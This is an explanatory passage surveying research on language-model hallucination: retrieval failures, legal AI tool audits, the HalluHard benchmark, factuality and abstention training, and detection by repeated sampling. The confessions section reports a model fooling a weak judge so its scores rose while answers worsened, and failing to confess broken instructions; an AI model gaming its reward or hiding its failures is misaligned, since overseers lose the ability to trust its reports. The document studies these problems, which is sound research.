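| Step that fails | Text in the model's input | Answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | A page on the nearby Forth Road Bridge, which opened on 4 September 1964 | "4 September 1964" | Faithful but false |
| Answer | "Work began in 1882, and the bridge opened on 4 March 1890." | "1882" | Unfaithful and false |
| Citation | The same sentence, and a page about the bridge's steel | "4 March 1890", citing the page about steel | True, but the cited page does not support it |

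A better search program would prevent only the search failure. An entailment checker that compares the answer with the retrieved text would flag the year 1882 but accept 1964, because the page on the road bridge supports that date. Someone has to open the cited page to find the bad citation.

Tamber, Bao and colleagues report that models given relevant text still frequently contradict it or add unsupported information. Their paper, *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, is about Vectara's tests.

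### From Wikipedia passages to web browsers

Patrick Lewis and colleagues, most of them at Facebook, introduced the name "retrieval-augmented generation" in 2020. They split Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words and trained a search model together with a text-generating one. One version of their system weighted each possible answer by how relevant the supporting passages seemed:

P(answer | question) = Σ P(passage | question) × P(answer | question, passage)

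Suppose the search model gives the passage on the Forth Bridge a probability of 0.7 and the one on the road bridge 0.3. If the generator assigns "1890" a probability of 0.9 with the Forth Bridge passage and 0.1 with the road bridge passage, the total probability of "1890" is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66. A wrong passage near the top of the results therefore lowers the chance of a correct answer but doesn't always cause an error.

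The system answered 44.5% of a set of real Google queries correctly, compared with 34.5% for a much larger model without retrieval. The team also asked it about 82 political offices whose holders had changed between 2016 and 2018. It named about 70% of the office-holders correctly when it had a copy of Wikipedia from the right year, and 12% or fewer when the copy was from the wrong year. Replacing the documents updated its answers without retraining.

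Kurt Shuster and colleagues at Facebook applied retrieval to conversation in 2021. They measured how many words a chatbot's reply shared with the Wikipedia passage a person had used to write the reference reply. They also had people judge whether replies contained invented facts. Retrieval reduced the share of hallucinated replies by more than half.

OpenAI's WebGPT, published in December 2021, ran its own searches, whereas in the earlier systems a program ran the search and the model only read the results. OpenAI trained GPT-3 to use a simple text-only web browser, in which it could search, follow links, scroll and save quotations. It then wrote its answer from the quotations it had saved. It learned first from recordings of people doing the task and then from people's preferences between pairs of answers. On questions from a Reddit forum for simple explanations, judges preferred the best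 version's answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time. On TruthfulQA, 75% of its answers were truthful and 54% were both truthful and informative, well above plain GPT-3 but below the human results. The researchers warned that a model trained this way might learn to select sources that judges find convincing instead of ones that are fair.

DeepMind's GopherCite, from March 2022, had to support each answer with a word-for-word quotation from a page found through Google. The software restricted the model's choice of tokens so that it could not alter the quotation. Judges found the answer plausible and the quotation sufficient for 80% of a set of factual questions and 67% of a set of Reddit questions. These figures rose to about 90% and 80% when the system declined to answer the third of the questions it was least confident about. DeepMind's researchers pointed out that an answer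 supported by a quotation can still be false. For example, when asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan.

Commercial chatbots now decide whether to search, read the results, and search again if they need more information. This works very well on short questions. GPT-4o answered 38% of SimpleQA questions correctly without searching, and a version of it built for search answered 90% correctly.

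Search also seems to narrow the differences between models. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports that Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4% on the closed-book questions in the FACTS tests, while Claude Opus 4.5 scored 30.6%. On the search test, they scored 83.8% and 73.2%. The two tests use different questions, so the figures don't measure how much search helped either model.

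### Legal research tools that promised no hallucinations

Companies that sell legal databases were among the first to advertise retrieval as a cure for hallucination. LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and an executive at Thomson Reuters, which owns the database Westlaw, said retrieval reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero". Magesh, Surani and colleagues at Stanford and Yale tested these claims in *Hallucination-Free?* (2024). They registered their plan in advance, so they could not choose questions or measures after seeing the results.

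The team put just over 200 questions to three legal tools and to GPT-4, which had no legal database. Some were general, such as bar exam questions. Others depended on a particular court or date, asked for a simple fact about a case, or contained a false premise. People graded every response for whether it was correct and whether its sources supported it. A response counted as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source for something the source did not support. A refusal, or a correct answer without proper citations, counted as incomplete.

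The last column below is calculated from the published percentages and leaves out incomplete responses.

| Tool | Accurate | Hallucinated | Incomplete | Hallucinated, as a share of complete responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 17% | 18% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 33% | 25% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | about 20% | 17% | over 60% | over 40% |
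| GPT-4 | 49% | 43% | 8% | 47% |

Law librarians still quote hallucination rates of 17% to 33% for AI legal research tools. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI have the same headline rate, but Ask Practical Law AI's rate is low because it left most questions without a complete answer. When it did answer completely, it gave wrong or badly sourced answers almost as often as GPT-4.

Magesh and colleagues explain that retrieval is hard in law because search programs mostly look for similar text, but whether a decision applies also depends on the court, the date and how later courts treated it. In a trial run before the main test, Lexis+ AI answered a question about abortion law from text that was real and on topic, but it gave the "undue burden" standard from *Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. Asked for notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a judge who does not exist, the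 same tool offered a case called *Luther v. Locke*, probably because the search matched the name.

Other errors came from the writing step. Westlaw's tool described a nonexistent paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules. Ask Practical Law AI accepted a user's mistaken belief that Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg had not joined the decision legalising same-sex marriage, and added false details.

Thomson Reuters objected that the first version of the study, from May 2024, had tested Ask Practical Law AI instead of its main research product. The researchers said the company had refused them access to that product. They were then able to test it and added the results in June. Thomson Reuters replied that its own tests had found the Westlaw tool about 90% accurate on the kinds of question its customers ask. Both figures could be right, since the Stanford team designed its questions partly to expose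 weaknesses. LexisNexis said it had promised that its links lead to real documents, not that every answer would be perfect. Under that interpretation, the advertisement could be true of a tool that hallucinated in 17% of its responses.

In October 2025 the testing company Vals AI compared three newer legal research tools and ChatGPT with a group of lawyers, and all four products scored higher than the lawyers. Neither LexisNexis nor Thomson Reuters took part, so the comparison can't show whether their tools' error rates have fallen since 2024.

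### HalluHard: checking the source and the claim separately

LexisNexis's defence depends on the difference between citing a real document and citing one that supports the claim. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) measured the two separately. Its benchmark has 950 opening questions, 250 each on law, academic research and medical guidelines and 200 on programming. Most of the legal questions come from the Stanford study. A language model wrote the research questions from the abstracts of papers published up to 2023, half of them with over 1,000 citations and half with between 5 and 30.

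The test runs as follows:

1. The model answers the opening question, with instructions to cite a source for every factual claim.
2. Another language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, which makes a conversation of three turns.
3. In law, research and medicine, a program extracts claims with their citations and picks five from each answer.
4. A judge model searches for each cited source, up to five times if necessary, and reads the full text, including PDFs.
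5. The judge decides whether the source exists as cited and whether it fully supports the claim. The claim counts as hallucinated if either check fails.

For code, the judge checks the whole response for software packages, functions or settings that do not exist. A single such error makes the response count as a hallucination. The team used all 200 conversations in programming but, to save money, only 100 in each of the other three fields.

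Fan and colleagues tested two models both with and without web search:

| Hallucination rate | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medicine | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Code | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

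Search halved Claude's average hallucination rate, but nearly all of the improvement came from research and medicine. Claude's rate for code rose slightly, as did GPT-5.2's rate for law. The average also combines rates for individual claims with rates for whole responses, so the results for each field are more informative.

Under the test's instructions for judging legal claims, a citation fails if one detail, such as the year, is wrong, or if the source supports only part of the claim. A true statement with a faulty page reference therefore counts as a hallucination. This strictness is reasonable for a legal brief, where someone will look up the page, but it makes the hallucination rates higher than the share of false statements. The test therefore does not show, as The Decoder reported, that Claude with search produced incorrect information in nearly a third of cases.

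The judge also makes mistakes. Two postgraduate students labelled about 120 claims from the research questions, and the judge agreed with them on 97.0% of the citations and 87.9% of the decisions about support. SAFE, the earlier checker that reads only search excerpts, agreed with them on 94.0% and 81.8%. The judge's 12% error rate on support is too small to explain Claude's drop from 84% to 30%, but it could matter when comparing two models a few points apart. Nobody reported the same check for law or medicine.

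All the models in the study came out between August and December 2025. Without search, the average rates ranged from 53.8% for GPT-5.2 Thinking to 85.1% for GPT-5-nano, and larger models generally did better than smaller ones from the same company. Letting a model reason before it answered helped GPT models but not DeepSeek's. Increasing the amount of reasoning did not reliably help, partly because the answers became longer and contained more claims.

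### Real sources that do not support the claim

On the research questions, search corrected invented references much more effectively than unsupported content:

| Research questions | Reference fails | Content unsupported | Content unsupported, among claims whose reference passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 29.5% | 24% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 28.1% | 73.8% | 64% |
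| GPT-5.2 Thinking with search | 6.4% | 51.6% | 48% |

A source that does not exist can't support a claim, so almost every failed reference also counts as unsupported content. Removing invented references would therefore lower the middle column even if the model described real papers no more accurately. The last column, calculated from the published rates, excludes this effect. Claude became much more accurate about the papers it cited, while about half of GPT-5.2's claims with a valid reference still lacked support.

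Search affects the two errors differently because avoiding them takes different amounts of reading. A search result shows a paper's title, authors and year, which is enough to write a correct reference, but the support for a specific claim may be in a table deep in the paper. Fan and colleagues report that the models could not open PDF files from the links they found, and many papers are available mainly as PDFs. A model that cannot open a paper has only the title and perhaps the abstract, and must fill in the details from memory. Its memory is weakest for those details, because many web pages repeat a paper's title but few repeat its detailed findings.

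The choice of sources probably explains much of the gap between the two models. Claude cited more encyclopaedia pages, whose text a model can read directly, while GPT-5.2 cited more research papers. A low rate of unsupported claims can therefore mean that a model chose sources it could read more easily. A researcher might still prefer the original paper, if someone checks it.

This also makes unsupported content the easier problem to treat. Developers could give models the full text of documents, or run a check like HalluHard's before showing an answer, though this would take more searches and computing. The judge in the study could already download and read PDFs that the tested models could not.

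### Errors that carry over, and questions on obscure subjects

In law, research and medicine, hallucination rates rose in later turns. The model receives the whole conversation each time, including its own mistakes, and may treat those mistakes as fact. Fan's team counted how many incorrect references from the first turn of the research conversations reappeared later. The share ranged from about 4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner and Claude Opus 4.5 to 20% for GPT-5.2 without reasoning, so direct repetition accounts for only some of the new errors. Rates fell for code, probably because the follow-up questions were narrower, such as a request to fix one function.

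Search can help only if the model uses it, and a model that decides for itself when to search has to recognise when it lacks the information. Fan and colleagues tested this with 350 short questions, some about things they had invented and others about real but obscure ones, such as the dimensions of a painting in a local gallery or who wrote a rarely cited paper. Models often declined the questions about invented things but tended to guess about the obscure ones. The researchers suggest that obscure subjects appear in the training data often enough to prompt a guess but too rarely to make it reliable. GPT-5.2 declined more of these questions when it reasoned first.

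## Training models to be accurate and to abstain

Even with search, a model has to detect when it lacks information. Developers can try to improve this after pretraining by training the model to make fewer false statements or to decline questions it would probably get wrong.

### What general preference training changed

OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT paper gave early figures on how later training affects hallucination. The figures cover "closed-domain" tasks, such as summarising a supplied text, where the output should contain only information from the input. GPT-3 made up information in 41% of cases. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained on human preferences, did so in 21%. The preference training may not have caused the drop, because a version trained only on example answers hallucinated less than the finished model. The figures measure faithfulness to a source, so they are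 limited evidence about hallucination on closed-book questions.

The GPT-4 Technical Report (2023) found that GPT-4's expected calibration error on multiple-choice exam questions rose from 0.007 after pretraining to 0.074 after reinforcement learning. To calculate this error, evaluators group answers by the model's confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. A model that is 90% confident in every answer and right 70% of the time has an error of 0.2. Reinforcement learning also considerably raised GPT-4's score on TruthfulQA, so a model's answers can become more truthful while its probabilities become less reliable for judging which answers are right.

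### Preferring the text with fewer false claims

People who compare two fluent answers can easily miss a false date, and checking every claim is expensive. Professional fact-checkers needed about nine minutes for one machine-written biography. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, therefore had a program choose the preferred answer. They trained small Llama models from Meta as follows:

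1. The model writes ten short biographies of each of 296 well-known people. It also answers six questions about each of 150 medical conditions, six times per question.
2. GPT-3.5 splits each text into atomic claims.
3. A program scores each claim. One version checks it against Wikipedia, as FActScore does. The other uses no documents. It turns the claim into a question, collects 20 answers from a model, and takes the share that belong to the largest group of matching answers.
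4. For every two texts written for the same prompt, the program marks the one with the higher average score as preferred. Ten biographies make 45 pairs, so 296 people supply up to 13,320.
5. An algorithm called direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model on the pairs.

DPO minimises this loss for each pair:

loss = −log σ(β × [log(P_new(preferred) / P_old(preferred)) − log(P_new(rejected) / P_old(rejected))])

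P_old is the probability the model gave a text before this training, and P_new is the probability it gives now. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the training holds the model to its starting point. The loss falls when the preferred text gains more probability, relative to that starting point, than the rejected text.

The team tested Llama-2 on 59 people who were not in the training set:

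| Version of Llama-2 | True claims per biography | False claims per biography | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on example texts only | 12.2 | 5.2 | 70.1% |
| Meta's chat version | 19.0 | 6.4 | 74.8% |
| DPO with Wikipedia scores | 17.1 | 2.0 | 89.5% |
| DPO with scores from repeated answers | 11.3 | 2.1 | 84.6% |

On medical questions, the share of true claims was 63.6% for Meta's chat version and 78.3% after DPO with Wikipedia scores.

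These figures come from the same kind of program that chose the training pairs, so the model might have learned to exploit the program's mistakes. That is unlikely to explain most of the gain, however. When people rated biographies written by the older Llama-1, accuracy rose from 58% before DPO to 85% after it, an increase as large as the one the program measured.

The trained model made about two fewer true claims per biography than Meta's chat version, and the version without documents made about eight fewer. GPT-4 also judged the Wikipedia-trained Llama-1 less conversational than its predecessor in 31 of 40 comparisons, and some biographies presented events out of order. *FLAME* (2024) reports a similar conflict. Preference training for helpfulness encourages long, detailed answers, while training for factuality discourages false claims, and training for only one can harm the other. Training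 on both kinds of preference improved helpfulness and factuality.

DPO also learns from whole texts. Suppose a biography of John Fowler with seven true claims and one false one is preferred to another with four true and four false. Training then makes the false claim in the first more probable and the true claims in the second less probable. *Mask-DPO* (2025) addresses this by labelling each sentence and learning only from the correct sentences in the preferred text and the incorrect ones in the rejected text.

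### Teaching refusal by example

None of this gives a model an explicit reason to decline a question. In 2023, two research teams added one by first finding out which questions a model could already answer.

In R-Tuning, Hanning Zhang and colleagues asked the model the training questions and compared its answers with the correct ones. They added "I am sure" to the examples it had answered correctly and "I am unsure" to the rest, then fine-tuned it on both groups with the usual next-token objective. Another version replaces the answers in the unsure group with a refusal.

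Yuqing Yang and colleagues, in "Alignment for Honesty", sampled several answers to each question and trained the model to decline when too few were right. They also proposed measuring useful and needless refusals separately, which a single refusal rate would combine. Suppose a model originally answers 40 of 100 questions correctly. After training, it declines 45 of the 60 it got wrong and 6 of the 40 it got right, and its other answers stay the same. Its overall refusal rate is 51%, but its "prudence" is 45/60, or 75%, and its "over-conservativeness" is 6/40, or 15%.

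### What a reward teaches a model that is 30% sure

Refusal examples are fixed before training begins, although the model changes as it learns. Reinforcement learning instead scores the answers the model gives at each stage, so the result depends on the reward. Suppose a model's best answer has a 30% chance of being right:

| Reward for right, declined and wrong | Expected reward for answering | Reward for declining | Better choice |
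|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3 | 0 | Answer |
| 1, −1, −1 | 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 1 = −0.4 | −1 | Answer |
| 1, 0, −1 | 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 1 = −0.4 | 0 | Decline |

The first row is the usual reward for training reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The second looks stricter but still encourages guessing, because it gives a refusal the same penalty as an error. The third is the threshold scoring rule from the debate about benchmarks, with the threshold at 50%.

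### Why o3 hallucinated more than o1

On 16 April 2025 OpenAI (2025) published the *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card*, a safety report on two new reasoning models. OpenAI compared them with the older o1 on SimpleQA and on PersonQA, its own set of questions about people:

| | o1 | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA accuracy | 47% | 59% | 36% |
| PersonQA hallucination rate | 16% | 33% | 48% |
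| SimpleQA accuracy | 47% | 49% | 20% |
| SimpleQA hallucination rate | 44% | 51% | 79% |

OpenAI attributed o4-mini's result to its size, since smaller models know less about the world. It wrote that o3 made more claims overall, and therefore more correct and more false ones, and that explaining this would take further research.

The PersonQA figures fit that description. The system card does not clearly state whether the hallucination rate is a share of all questions or of attempted answers, but o3 declined to answer less often than o1 in either case. If the rate is a share of all questions, o1 gave neither a right nor a wrong answer to 37% of them, and o3 to only 8%. Out of every 100 questions, o3 therefore attempted 29 more than o1, and got 12 more right and 17 more wrong. Subtracting wrong answers from right ones would then give o1 a score of 31 and o3 a score of 26, even though o3 answered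 more questions correctly. If the rate is a share of attempted answers, o1 declined about 44% of questions and o3 about 12%.

This does not explain why o3 attempted more. Neil Chowdhury of the research group Transluce suggested to TechCrunch that the reinforcement learning used for these models might amplify problems that other training usually reduces. OpenAI did not publish an experiment that could test his suggestion. Willison (2025) noted that OpenAI had apparently shared no details of PersonQA, and doubted that the result justified dozens of headlines.

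The small GPT-5 reasoning model declined to answer about half of the SimpleQA questions, while the earlier o4-mini declined almost none, so training a model to reason does not have to produce so much guessing. But the full GPT-5 still guessed often on AA-Omniscience, and neither result shows which change in training made the smaller model more cautious.

### Problems with no answer

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) directly tested the effect of reinforcement learning on four small open models in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. They used OpenAI's o3-mini to alter competition mathematics problems to make them unsolvable. In one problem, the solver had to identify the number erased from a list of consecutive whole numbers starting with 1, given the average of the rest. The altered version omitted "starting with 1", so several answers were possible. A model trained with ordinary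 reinforcement learning assumed that the list had 18 numbers and answered 37.

Every prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. One of the four models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from the Chinese company Alibaba, did so on 30% of a separate set of unanswerable problems written by people. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewarded only correct solutions, reduced this rate to 8%. All four models refused less often after this training.

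The team then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and gave the full reward for declining them. The same model now declined 85% of the separate set. It was less accurate than after ordinary training, scoring 85% instead of 90% on primary-school mathematics and 50% instead of 57% on a set of competition problems. The smallest model hardly changed until unanswerable problems made up 30% of its training set.

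The result supports the view that rewarding correct answers in training can make a model less cautious, though it doesn't prove that this happened to o3. The remedy also has limits. Shi and colleagues gave no reward for either a wrong answer or a refusal on a solvable problem, so a model that was 30% sure of its answer would still get more reward on average by guessing. The training teaches a model to recognize when a question lacks information, which is different from recognizing a gap in its own knowledge. In a sample the researchers checked by hand, about 13% of o3-mini's altered problems were unsuitable, some because they were still solvable, so the training probably rewarded some needless refusals.

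### A penalty for wrong answers

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained models with rewards of 1, 0 and −1. It used factual questions from a collection called CRAG, and a language model graded the answers. Zhepei Wei, who led this work at the University of Virginia and Meta, is a different person from the two Weis who worked on SimpleQA and LongFact.

For each question, the model writes a group of answers. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from the reward for each answer, divides the result by the spread of the rewards, and makes answers with positive results more probable. The average is

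(right answers − wrong answers) / all answers in the group

A refusal earns 0, so it scores above the group's average whenever the group has more wrong answers than right ones. If a model produces one right answer, one refusal and two wrong answers, the average is −0.25 and training makes refusal more likely. Once the model has learned enough to produce two right answers, one refusal and one wrong answer, the average is +0.25 and training makes refusal less likely. If a right answer earns 1 and both refusals and wrong answers earn −1, a group of only refusals and wrong answers gives the model nothing to learn from, because every response has the same reward.

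The following results are for Llama-3.1-8B on CRAG, with retrieved documents in the prompt. Some figures in the "Declined" column are calculated from the others.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond Meta's own | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers | 50.7% | 49.3% | 0% |
| The team's version of R-Tuning | 48.4% | 33.1% | 18.5% |
| Rewards 1, −1, −1 | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
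| Rewards 1, 0, −1 (TruthRL) | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

TruthRL more than halved the wrong answers and still raised accuracy above the original model's. Compared with training on the rewards that punish refusal, it gave about 8 fewer right answers and 29 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions, averaged over four tests with documents. Most people would accept that exchange for medical advice, but perhaps not for questions where a wrong answer does little harm.

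The team also tried other rewards for declining. With −0.5, the model declined 15.4% of the questions and got 26.9% wrong. With +0.5, it declined 33.7% and got 15.8% wrong. Wei and colleagues conclude that 0 strikes the best balance, but they scored the three models by right answers minus wrong ones, which also gives a refusal 0 points. If each refusal were worth half a point, the model trained with +0.5 would beat the one trained with 0 by 51.6 to 49.2. The best reward therefore depends on how much a refusal is worth to users, which a developer would need to decide first.

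### Stating a confidence

A refusal hides an answer that has a 40% chance of being right, even from a user who would like to see it. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, instead trained a model to give an answer and state its confidence in it. Their method, RLCR, adds a squared-error term to the usual reward:

reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. For the model that is 30% sure, the expected reward depends on what it says:

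| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.09 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | −0.27 |
| 100% | 1 | −1 | −0.40 |

The true figure earns the most. In general, if p is the chance that the answer is right, the expected reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)²

The second term on the right is zero only when q equals p, so the model should state its real chance of being right. Its expected score is then p², which is highest when it chooses the answer most likely to be correct.

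Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the squared error alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. The team also shows that a logarithmic penalty, another standard way to score probabilities, can encourage the same behavior even when a correct answer earns a point. With that combination, an answer that has a 30% chance of being correct and is given with 30% confidence would have an expected reward of about −0.31, while an answer certain to be wrong and given with 0% confidence would earn 0.

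The researchers trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on 20,000 questions, each with several paragraphs of text that sometimes lacked the information needed to answer. Ordinary training with rewards of 1 and 0 produced 63.0% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.37. With RLCR, accuracy was 62.1% and the error was 0.03. Asking the ordinarily trained model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence reduced its error only to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

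*RL-ARC* (2026) starts from the same combination of correctness and squared error and adds the model's reasoning as a guide to its confidence.

### Caution on unfamiliar subjects

Wei and colleagues tested whether their models had learned when to be cautious in general, or only which of their training questions to refuse. After training the models on CRAG's factual questions, they gave them primary-school mathematics problems. The original Llama model solved 83.0% of the problems. The model trained with their version of R-Tuning declined to answer 91.3% and solved 2.4%, while the one trained with TruthRL declined 2.7% and solved 84.6%.

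The original R-Tuning paper reported that the ability to refuse carried over to other tasks. The poor maths result may reflect how the TruthRL paper implemented R-Tuning, replacing the answer with "I don't know" if all 256 sampled responses to a question were wrong. Because it declined so often, this version had a lower hallucination rate on the maths problems than TruthRL, 6.4% against 12.7%.

After Shi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on unanswerable maths problems, it declined 99% of a set of unanswerable factual questions. This result also calls for caution, because they did not report how often the model declined factual questions that have answers. They measured needless refusals only through accuracy on maths problems, so a model that had learned to refuse nearly all factual questions would have got the same score.

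The RLCR model's stated confidence was only partly reliable on unfamiliar kinds of questions. On six tests unlike its training data, its average calibration error was 0.21, much lower than the ordinarily trained model's 0.46 but seven times its own error on familiar questions. Damani and colleagues also sampled several answers to the same question and added up the average confidence for each distinct answer. Since only one could be right, the total should not exceed 100%, but on unfamiliar tests it often did. A company that hides answers below a chosen confidence would therefore first need to check how accurate the model's stated confidence is on the company's own subject.

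### Training a model to report its own failures

OpenAI has also tried rewarding honesty separately from the answer. Its *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a confession after its answer. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate model scores the confession for honesty and completeness. That score does not affect the reward for the original answer, so the model is not penalized for admitting a fault.

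In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote 12 or 18 after each sentence, but some of the counts were wrong. In its confession, it reported that it had not met the requirement.

Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, including hallucination, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess it in 4.4% of cases on average. This is a share of all cases, not just those where the model broke an instruction. If it had broken instructions in 20% of cases, for example, it would have concealed or missed 22% of its failures.

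OpenAI also trained a model using a weak judge that the model could fool. The model's answers got worse while their scores from the judge rose, but its confessions became more accurate. Boaz Barak and three colleagues at OpenAI, quoted by Willison (2026), compare the method to an "anonymous tip line" that rewards a model for turning itself in and lets it keep the reward it got for misbehaving.

The approach assumes that telling the truth is easier than inventing a story that will convince the judge. In *Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one contributor accepts that this is probably true today but doubts it will last. If a capable model reports that nothing is wrong, checking that report can be as hard as checking the original answer.

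A more immediate limit for hallucination is that a model can confess only the mistakes it recognises. OpenAI found that nearly all the missed confessions came from real confusion, either because instructions were ambiguous or because the model had not recognised its mistake. A model that invents a citation to complete a bibliography may have some internal sign that it is guessing, which confession training could bring out, but a model that has learned the wrong opening date for a bridge as a fact has no such sign.

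## Detecting errors from repeated answers and internal activity

Retraining a model is expensive, and most organisations that use one can't do it. Cheaper methods leave the model as it is and look for signs of uncertainty, either in its answers or in the numbers it computes while writing them. Software can then hide the doubtful text, mark it for the reader or try to correct it.

### Asking the model whether it is right

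The simplest method is to ask the model whether its answer is true. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) had Anthropic's models answer a question, then showed them the question again with the proposed answer and two options, true and false. They used the probability that the model assigned to "true", which they called P(True), as its confidence in the answer.

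P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50% without examples in the prompt, but reasonably well calibrated with 20 worked examples. Answers to which the largest model (52 billion parameters) gave a P(True) above 50% were far more likely to be right than its answers in general. Showing a model five of its own sampled answers before it judged one of them also helped on short-answer tasks. Models judged the answers of smaller models more accurately than their own, perhaps because they tend to rate their own answers as plausible.

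The team also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they knew the answer. For each trivia question they collected 30 answers, and an extra output of the model learned to predict the share that were right. They measured success by AUROC, which here is the probability that a question the model can answer gets a higher score than one it can't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector 1. These are the results for the largest model:

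| Test questions | Trained on trivia only | Trained on trivia, arithmetic, stories and code |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Last word of a story passage | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Short computer programs | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Primary-school maths problems | 0.62 | 0.75 |

After training on trivia alone, the model could hardly predict which stories it would complete correctly. Training on more varied data improved its predictions even for the maths problems, which neither training set contained.

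### Comparing an answer with other answers

Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, described a method that needs only a model's text, so it also works on commercial chatbots that don't reveal their probabilities. They reasoned that a model will repeat a fact it has stored in most of its answers, while invented details will change from one answer to the next. The most accurate version works as follows:

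1. The model writes an answer, then 20 more answers to the same prompt with random draws.
2. For each sentence of the first answer, a language model reads each of the other answers and decides whether it supports the sentence.
3. Each "yes" counts as 0 and each "no" as 1. The average is the sentence's score, and a high score suggests a hallucination.

If 15 of 20 other biographies of John Fowler fail to support the sentence that he was born in Leeds, its score is 0.75.

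The team tested the method on 238 passages that GPT-3 had written in the style of Wikipedia, mostly about people. Annotators found errors in 73% of the 1,908 sentences. The method's scores for whole passages correlated at 0.78 with the annotators' ratings, while scores based on GPT-3's own token probabilities reached at most 0.58. Comparing each passage with the real Wikipedia paragraph gave a correlation of 0.86, so checking against a source still works better when one is available. The method was less effective at picking out completely false sentences from passages that were partly right, scoring 53% where a random ordering would score 30%.

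It also needs a lot of computation. The passages have eight sentences on average, so checking a passage takes 20 extra answers and 160 judgements. With four extra answers, the correlation was still 0.76. A version that needs much less computation looks for words that rarely appear in the other answers, and it had a correlation of 0.65. *SelfCheck-Eval*, a later framework, refines this version by combining the counts of words with similar meanings.

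### Semantic entropy

Entropy measures how widely a set of probabilities is spread. If a model gives the same answer in several wordings, the entropy of the exact texts will be high even though the meaning never changes. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a paper in *Nature*, avoided this problem by grouping the answers by meaning first:

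1. The model answers the same question ten times with random draws.
2. A second language model compares the answers. Two answers belong to the same group if each entails the other in the context of the question.
3. The program adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group. If the model doesn't reveal its probabilities, the program uses each group's share of the answers.
4. It computes the entropy of the groups, where P(c) is the probability of group c:

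semantic entropy = −Σ P(c) × ln P(c)

The following examples use five answers to "In which year did the Forth Bridge open?" and the version based on shares. Entropy is in nats because the formula uses natural logarithms.

| Five answers | Shares | Calculation | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four say 1890, one says 1882 | 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.8 × 0.22 + 0.2 × 1.61 | 0.50 |
| Five different years | 0.2 each | 5 × 0.2 × 1.61 | 1.61 |
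| All say 1890 | 1 | 1 × 0 | 0 |
| All say 1882 | 1 | 1 × 0 | 0 |

The last two rows have the same score, although one answer is right and the other wrong. Semantic entropy measures how much the answers vary, so an error that the model repeats every time scores zero. Suppose nine out of ten sentences on a subject in a model's training corpus give the same wrong year, and the model therefore gives that year 90% of the time. The probability that all five of its answers give that year is 0.9⁵, or about 59%.

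Farquhar and colleagues designed the method only for errors that vary arbitrarily, which they call confabulations. In one of their examples, a model given identical instructions sometimes names the correct target of the cancer drug sotorasib and sometimes a similar but wrong one. They exclude common misconceptions, lies told for a reward and systematic failures of reasoning.

They tested six open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters on five sets of questions: trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, real Google queries and simple maths problems. They left out the accompanying documents because the models made too few errors to study when given them. AUROC here is the probability that a right answer gets a higher confidence score than a wrong one.

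| Method | Average AUROC over 30 combinations of model and test |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| P(True) | 0.698 |
| Entropy of the exact wording | 0.691 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal activity | 0.687 |

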